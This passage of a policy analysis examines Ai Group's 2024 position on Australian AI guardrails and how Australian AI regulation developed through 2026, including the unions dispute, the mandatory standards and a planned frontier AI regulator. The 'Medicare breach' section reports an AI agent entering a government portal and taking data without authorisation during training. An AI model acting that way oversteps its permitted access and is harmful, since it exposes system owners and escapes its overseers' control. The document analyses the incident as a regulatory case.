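The 2020 submission and both 2024 submissions do not mention the EU Act, so Ai Group's resistance to an EU-style law is an inference. The inference is reasonable given those preferences and Ai Group's warning in June 2024 that costs not imposed in competing economies would make Australian jobs less secure. Still, the test Ai Group set in 2020 would allow for an AI regulator if existing regulators could not do the work.

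Some of what Ai Group asked for in October would be easier under Option 3. An AI regulator would be the obvious choice to run a central repository of test results and a national certification program, and Options 1 and 2 would not create a body with that job. Exceptions in an AI Act might also have dealt with the concern about workplace relations, but only if workplace law matched the guardrails. Ai Group would have had to show that existing protections were as good as it believed, which its blend did not clearly require anyone to do.

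### Reaching the companies that build the models

A serious weakness of the blend is that existing regulators may have no power over developers. The department warned that Option 2 might not extend duties to developers because existing laws are limited in scope. Ai Group was open to covering GPAI models, but it did not say which existing law would apply to their developers.

Suppose an overseas company trains a language model, an Australian software firm builds it into a CV scanner, and a manufacturer uses the scanner to choose staff. Workplace law covers the manufacturer as an employer, but it may not cover the software firm and is even less likely to cover the overseas company. Only the overseas company can test the model for dangerous abilities before release. If the model is faulty, a regulator could penalise the manufacturer for relying on it but might be unable to order the overseas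 company to fix it.

Existing regulators do, however, have some power over AI. The therapeutic goods regulator expects makers of medical software to show where their training data came from and how good it is. In June 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, registered a standard with duties for platforms that distribute open-source models and for the riskiest consumer services that generate content. As the department noted, that standard focuses on online content, and its AI duties target the most seriously harmful material, such as child sexual exploitation. The standard would not help someone wrongly rejected by a CV scanner.

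Parliament could widen the scope of an existing law when it added the guardrails, but widening enough laws to cover every important developer would recreate much of Option 3. It would be simpler to keep the blend for businesses that use AI and pass a short separate law for the developers of GPAI models. Ai Group did not propose this, though the British government was moving towards it. The department reported that the Sunak government, despite its sector-by-sector approach, was considering binding requirements for developers of highly capable GPAI systems, and that in July 2024 its successor had announced legislation on the most powerful models.

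### International coherence

Ai Group described international regulatory coherence as "paramount". It argued that common rules would help data move across borders, spare businesses conflicting or duplicate requirements, attract foreign investment and let countries respond to new risks together. The argument about duplicate requirements is the strongest, while the one about data is weaker because none of the ten guardrails restricts sending data overseas.

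The blend only partly suits this goal. The department listed compatibility with the EU and Canada as a benefit of Option 3, and said Option 2 could also help by matching definitions used overseas. It listed no such benefit for Option 1, the part of the blend that Ai Group wanted for workplace relations. Recruitment was already on the EU's high-risk list, so a separate Australian regime for AI at work could diverge from European rules.

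An Australian company that sells hiring software in Europe may have to follow the EU AI Act whatever the Australian Parliament does. The lawyers Crowe and Kapilan (2024) noted in *EU regulates AI* that the Act applies outside the EU in certain cases and carries significant penalties. A similar Australian law would add little work for that company, while a different one would mean complying with two sets of rules. Firms that sell only in Australia, which may include many of Ai Group's smaller members, would gain less from a law that matches Europe's.

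Coherence does not settle the choice of option, though, because it depends more on what the rules require than on how many statutes contain them. A framework law and a standalone Act could each copy the EU's definitions or depart from them. The Productivity Commission rejected Option 3 even though it thought Australia should generally be a "regulation-taker" on AI, adopting international rules unless the country had a demonstrated need for its own.

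Ai Group did not say which countries' rules Australia should match. This was hard to decide in October 2024, because the main duties in the EU's law were not yet in force, Canada had only a bill, and Britain was changing its approach. International technical standards might have been safer to match, since any of the three regulatory options could refer to them. Ai Group had favoured this use of standards in 2020, but its support for coherence had limits then. It wanted an "Australian filter" before the country adopted international standards, because particular interests might have too much influence over them.

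### Rival answers to the same question

The Australian Academy of Science (2024) supported Option 3 in a submission dated 4 October, the same day as Ai Group's. It argued that AI developers need consistent rules across the economy, which an independent regulator would help provide, and that a standalone Act would adapt best to rapid changes in technology. It wanted the Act to draw on the Canadian and European models without placing disproportionate burdens on research and development.

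The Australian Academy of Science conceded that Option 3 would take the longest to implement, and called this a substantial risk because the guardrails were urgent. But the department thought Option 1 might take longer to cover the whole economy. Both could be right, because amending one law could give some firms duties fairly soon, while a standalone Act might take years to pass but then apply to every sector at once.

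The Productivity Commission, which also lodged its submission on 4 October, made the argument against Option 3 that Ai Group had left out. It said the government should first check whether existing law deals with a risk, then whether an amendment could close any gap, and create new regulation only if the benefits exceed the costs. It concluded that this approach "rules out option 3". It expected a standalone Act to overlap with other laws and to leave firms uncertain until courts had interpreted it, whereas courts have already tested many existing rules. It added that regulators' lack of money and skills, one weakness of Option 1, could be fixed if governments funded them properly.

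Ai Group's point about uncertainty has some merit, but it applies to the other options too. Courts would also have to interpret new guardrails inside old laws, and under Option 2 they might read the same definition differently in consumer and workplace cases. The Productivity Commission also preferred rules about outcomes to rules about particular technologies, but all three options would introduce guardrails written specifically for AI. Ai Group's own principle that parties should be accountable for the risks they can control supports duties on developers, which may not be possible under Options 1 and 2. Ai Group was unenthusiastic about Option 2 as well, because it suspected that the benefits of uniform definitions were overstated when most businesses that use AI already answer to several sets of rules.

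The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN), which represents phone and internet customers, supported Option 3, but the structure it proposed was closer to Ai Group's than that suggests. ACCAN's *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024) called for a standalone law as a "default baseline", with rules for particular domains where needed and a well-resourced independent regulator. Ai Group also wanted common rules plus special treatment for some domains, but the two differed on what would apply where Parliament had made no special rules. If Parliament did not amend workplace law, an employer with a high-risk rostering system would still have to follow the guardrails under ACCAN's plan, whereas under Ai Group's plan workplace law would impose none of them.

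## What happened after the submission, to December 2026

By December 2026 the Australian Parliament had not enacted any of the three legal options, and no firm had to follow the ten guardrails. The government dropped the idea of a dedicated AI law in 2025 and returned to it in 2026, this time for data centres and the developers of the most advanced models, groups that probably include few of Ai Group's members.

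### Existing law first

The Productivity Commission argued against a standalone AI Act in October 2024. In August 2025 it called AI-specific law a last resort, which counted against all three options for mandating the guardrails because each would have created duties specifically for AI.

Ai Group welcomed the commission's approach. In a 2025 media release, *AI adoption will drive productivity*, its chief executive, Innes Willox, agreed that governments should regulate behaviour and not technology. He pointed out that existing laws deal with discrimination, misinformation and unfair practices, and that a business may not misrepresent its products whether it uses a fax machine or an AI tool.

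That argument works well for conduct that is already illegal, but it is weaker against the guardrails, which are mostly duties to test, document and supervise a system before anything goes wrong. A ban on discrimination gives an employer a reason to check its CV scanner, but it does not require the company that built the scanner to test it or explain its limits.

The Australian Government released its *National AI Plan* on 2 December 2025. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the plan favoured voluntary guidance and targeted changes to existing laws over a single comprehensive framework. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* later reported that the government had also abandoned its plans for an AI Act like the EU's.

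The plan most resembles Option 1 from 2024, since both rely on existing laws and regulators. But Option 1 would have used those laws to make the guardrails binding, while the plan left most AI-specific safeguards voluntary. For example, the plan did not change the legal duties of a manufacturer that used a CV scanner.

Ai Group welcomed the National AI Plan. In *The pragmatic and impactful National AI Plan should help drive productivity*, Willox said the government shared the group's view that existing technology-neutral laws were robust enough to protect people from the "perceived dangers of AI". He described the new AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, as a safety net that would keep regulators informed.

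This is a harder line than Ai Group took in October 2024, when it recommended a blend of Options 1 and 2 and rejected none of the guardrails. If existing laws are robust enough, neither option is necessary. The new position is closer to Ai Group's June 2024 view that the workplace relations system was fit for purpose, extended to AI in general. Ai Group may not have changed its mind, though. The question in the 2024 paper was which of three ways of legislating would work best, so an organisation that preferred no new law could still have chosen the lightest.

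The Productivity Commission, which has an official role in advising the government, had given advice similar to Ai Group's, with a more detailed argument. The agreement between Ai Group and the government therefore doesn't show that one persuaded the other.

The foreign legislation that the 2024 paper drew on also met setbacks. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The EU's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. Ai Group had called international coherence "paramount", but Australia now had less settled foreign law to align with.

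### The dispute with the unions

Ai Group directed its strongest criticism in 2025 at the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, which had proposed a plan for regulating AI at work ahead of the government's economic roundtable that year. In an Ai Group statement, Willox said the plan would build union oversight into the introduction of AI and use government purchasing to reward businesses that reached agreements with unions.

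He urged the government to give the plan "short shrift". He expected it to add red tape, stifle innovation and weaken productivity, and he considered it a "stalking horse" for more union power in the workplace. He accepted that involving workers is sometimes beneficial, but said it is sometimes neither feasible nor desirable. He thought employers should generally decide how and when to adopt AI.

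The attack is consistent with Ai Group's 2024 submission, because none of the ten guardrails would have required a firm to reach an agreement with a union. The submission warned of "unintended consequences" in workplace relations without naming any. Judging by the attack, a larger role for unions is probably among those Ai Group most wanted to avoid.

The ACTU argues that workers need legal protection and a regulator to enforce it. In its release of 10 November 2026, *Unions strongly welcome PM's AI safety regulator and regulation*, it said unions had been asking for this since 2024 and accused some large companies of using AI to cut jobs, intensify work and make jobs worse. Its main example was Qantas, which announced that day that it would cut and outsource 850 jobs as it accelerated its use of AI. Two months earlier, the ACTU's new secretary, Donnelly (2026), had called for a licensing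 regime in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control*.

The Qantas example shows why workers want a say, but it is not evidence of unsafe AI. A company can cut hundreds of jobs with software that is accurate, secure and fair, and still comply with all ten guardrails. A rule about consultation or redundancy would address job losses more directly than a rule about testing models.

Willox gave no evidence that consulting workers slows the adoption of AI or makes it less productive. Staff who use a rostering system every day may notice its faults before their managers do, and a firm that hears from them early could save money. This supports consultation more than a union veto, and Willox's objection is much stronger against a veto.

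### Mandatory standards in July 2026

On 10 July 2026, the government still seemed to prefer existing regulators. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister responsible for the digital economy, said it would pursue AI safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", with new powers where necessary, according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026) by Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament.

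Five days later Prime Minister Albanese took a different approach, announcing a set of Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory" in a University of Sydney speech titled *AI in Australia's interests*. He said the response to AI had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector", and he aimed to bring legislation to Parliament in early 2027.

The standards were mainly about infrastructure and copyright. Operators of large data centres would have to:

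- underwrite new power supplies and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid;
- put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- use as little water as possible and pay for any extra water infrastructure they need.

Albanese also said that no company should train AI on Australian books, music, art or news unless the artist controls how the work is used and at what price. In *AI in Australia's interests*, the media release accompanying the speech, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the result as a single framework for large data centres and AI training.

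This is close to Option 3 in form, because one national law would impose the duties directly, but its substance has little to do with the 2024 proposals. The guardrails were meant to protect people affected by high-risk AI, such as a job applicant rejected by a CV scanner. The July standards would not have helped that applicant, and they imposed no duties on the employer or the company that sold the scanner.

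Albanese also set up an Office of AI in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. According to the department's *Office of AI*, its job is to coordinate the design of the standards and to "unlock AI training in Australia", so the same office is writing rules for the industry and trying to attract it. The office is not a regulator, and SBS reported that Greens senator David Shoebridge objected to its lack of statutory powers, while Opposition Leader Angus Taylor expected it to create more bureaucracy.

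On 20 July the government added a second set of plans that looks much more like Option 1. *AI Consumer safety priorities*, by Rowland, Wells and colleagues, divided the work among ministers according to the laws they oversee. One would legislate a digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to design their products to be safe and deal with potential harms in advance. Others would consult on privacy reform, write rules for automated decisions by federal agencies, and consider changes to consumer law. The consumer work would cover purchases by AI agents and surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about customers to set the prices they see.

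The ministers proposed no new law for AI at work. They left the subject to the Artificial Intelligence Workplace and Employment Forum, where the government meets employers and unions. Ai Group had asked in 2024 for a specific approach to workplace relations, and the forum is in a sense such an approach, although there is no evidence that the submission led to it. A forum can produce guidance or an agreement, but employers have no new duties unless Parliament or a regulator acts on its recommendations.

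Ai Group responded mildly to the Office of AI. In *AI office should focus on productivity economy wide benefits*, Willox called it "sensible" to coordinate AI policy from the Prime Minister's department, since AI affects employment, energy, land use and much else. He asked the government to decide quickly and to signal whether it would regulate with a "heavy or hidden hand". He warned that over-regulation would make Australia less competitive, and that data centre investors would go elsewhere if they did not feel welcome.

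Willox neither supported nor opposed making the standards mandatory. He still preferred light regulation, as he had in 2020, but he did not repeat his December 2025 claim that existing laws were robust enough to protect people from AI. The different subject may explain this better than a change of view, because the July standards were largely about power, water and copyright.

### The Medicare breach

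On 18 June an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into a public-facing Australian government portal that reports statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took information without authorisation. The government did not know about the breach when Albanese gave his July speech. OpenAI told the government in September and later apologised for both the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

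Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". It exposed two legal problems that had little to do with the amount of data taken.

It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law. Offences such as hacking usually depend on what a person knew or intended, and here an AI agent seems to have acted against its developer's intentions. This is a difficult case for Ai Group's view that existing law is robust enough. Willox's comparison of AI with a fax machine is sound when a business uses AI to mislead its customers, but not when an agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to enter.

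OpenAI was also slow to report the breach, which it eventually raised in an email to a generic public inbox. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, as Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported. Kwon said OpenAI had added monitoring so that staff could stop a model's training if the model used the internet in ways it should not. Rules that apply only once a company puts a model on the market would come too late for a failure during training.

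### A regulator for frontier AI

On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the standards legislation would also cover safety and security, and that a dedicated AI safety regulator would enforce it. The journalist Jacqueline So (2026), in *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*, listed six duties for AI companies. Most have a counterpart among the 2024 guardrails:

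| Duty announced in November 2026 | Closest 2024 guardrail | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment | 3. Protect systems and govern data | No stated duty to check the quality of training data |
| Identify and reduce major risks | 2. Manage risks | Limited to major risks |
| Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents | 8. Share information along the supply chain | Companies report to the government; in 2024, deployers would have reported to developers |
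| Allow independent assessment of models | 10. Assess conformity | The AI Safety Institute does the assessment; the 2024 paper left the assessor open |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | 1. Have and publish an accountability process | Concerned with the safety and security of models |
| Respond to new rules and standards as technology changes | None | New |

The guardrails with no counterpart include the ones that would have mattered most to workers and job applicants: human oversight, telling people when AI helps make a decision about them, and letting them challenge the result.

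The November plan is the closest the government has come to Option 3 since 2024. It combines one law, one regulator and direct penalties, but applies only to "frontier" AI companies. ABC News reported that the government uses "frontier" to mean the most advanced models of the day.

If an employer uses a CV scanner that runs on an overseas company's model, Ai Group's 2024 blend would probably have covered the employer but not the overseas company. The November plan covers the overseas company if its model is at the frontier, but places no obligations on the employer or the firm that built the scanner. A government that wanted to protect the job applicant and also prevent another Medicare breach would need both approaches.

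In 2024, Ai Group had asked for clearer indicators of when a general-purpose model is high-risk, and suggested capability as one. The frontier category depends on capability and leaves out the small models that worried Ai Group. But it is still vague because the cutting edge moves, so a model could be covered at its release and fall outside the definition a year later without becoming safer. Developers also have no figure to check before they start training, as they would with a computing threshold.

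The duty to report incidents also partly resembles the central repository that Ai Group proposed in 2024. There is no sign that the government took the idea from Ai Group, and the Medicare breach is enough to explain the duty.

The government had not set the size of the penalties by the time of the announcement. It accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the breach, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). One recommendation was to consider criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company liable if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would have to prove the company's failure, not the AI agent's intent.

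Enforcement may be difficult because most frontier developers are overseas. Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, said the regulator would be effective only if Australia became part of the frontier AI supply chain, which would mean attracting more of the computing used for training. Albanese intended the standards to apply to every frontier company that wanted to operate in Australia, so control over market access would give the government some leverage. But if the regulator forced a leading model out of the country, Australian businesses that relied on the model would lose it.

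The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked who would carry out the tests and how the government would know the testers were competent. The Productivity Commission had raised a similar point in 2024 about whether regulators had enough money and skills, and creating a new regulator does not remove that problem.

Ai Group's view of the proposed regulator is unclear. The group has repeatedly warned against over-regulation, but in 2020 it was willing to accept a new body that filled a real gap, and the Medicare breach is reasonable evidence of such a gap. The plan would also put few direct costs on the small firms that were the focus of its 2024 submission.

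### The parliamentary inquiry

Parliament had meanwhile begun its own inquiry, appointing the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026 to examine the opportunities and risks of AI and whether existing law was adequate. On 12 October the committee sent Albanese early advice prompted by the breach. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety, and to make early access for security agencies a condition of training new models in Australia. The November plan includes independent assessment, but by a government institute that may not have staff inside the companies.

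Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee's final report contained more than 40 recommendations. The committee backed an AI safety regulator, which fits Option 3, and a permanent parliamentary committee to follow the technology. It also wanted AI companies to pay Australian creators whose work they use to train models, and to face penalties if they do not.

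The committee was gentler with employers. It heard that staff often experience AI as something management imposes on them, and it recommended that the government encourage earlier and more genuine consultation before a new tool goes live. This falls well short of the union oversight that Willox attacked in 2025, and unlike the 2024 options, it would not bind anyone. The committee also proposed programs to help businesses, especially small and medium-sized ones, understand the benefits of AI. Ai Group had asked for training and advice for such firms in 2024, but so had others, so the recommendations are not evidence of its influence.

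It is also unclear whether Ai Group gave evidence to the inquiry. The "business lobby" in The Queenslander's *Business lobby looks beyond the hype and risks of AI* (2026) is the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, not Ai Group. The chamber told the committee that businesses wanted practical guidance tailored to their industries, and that many had not yet built the basic skills to benefit fully from AI. Ai Group's members had given much the same answers in its March 2024 survey.
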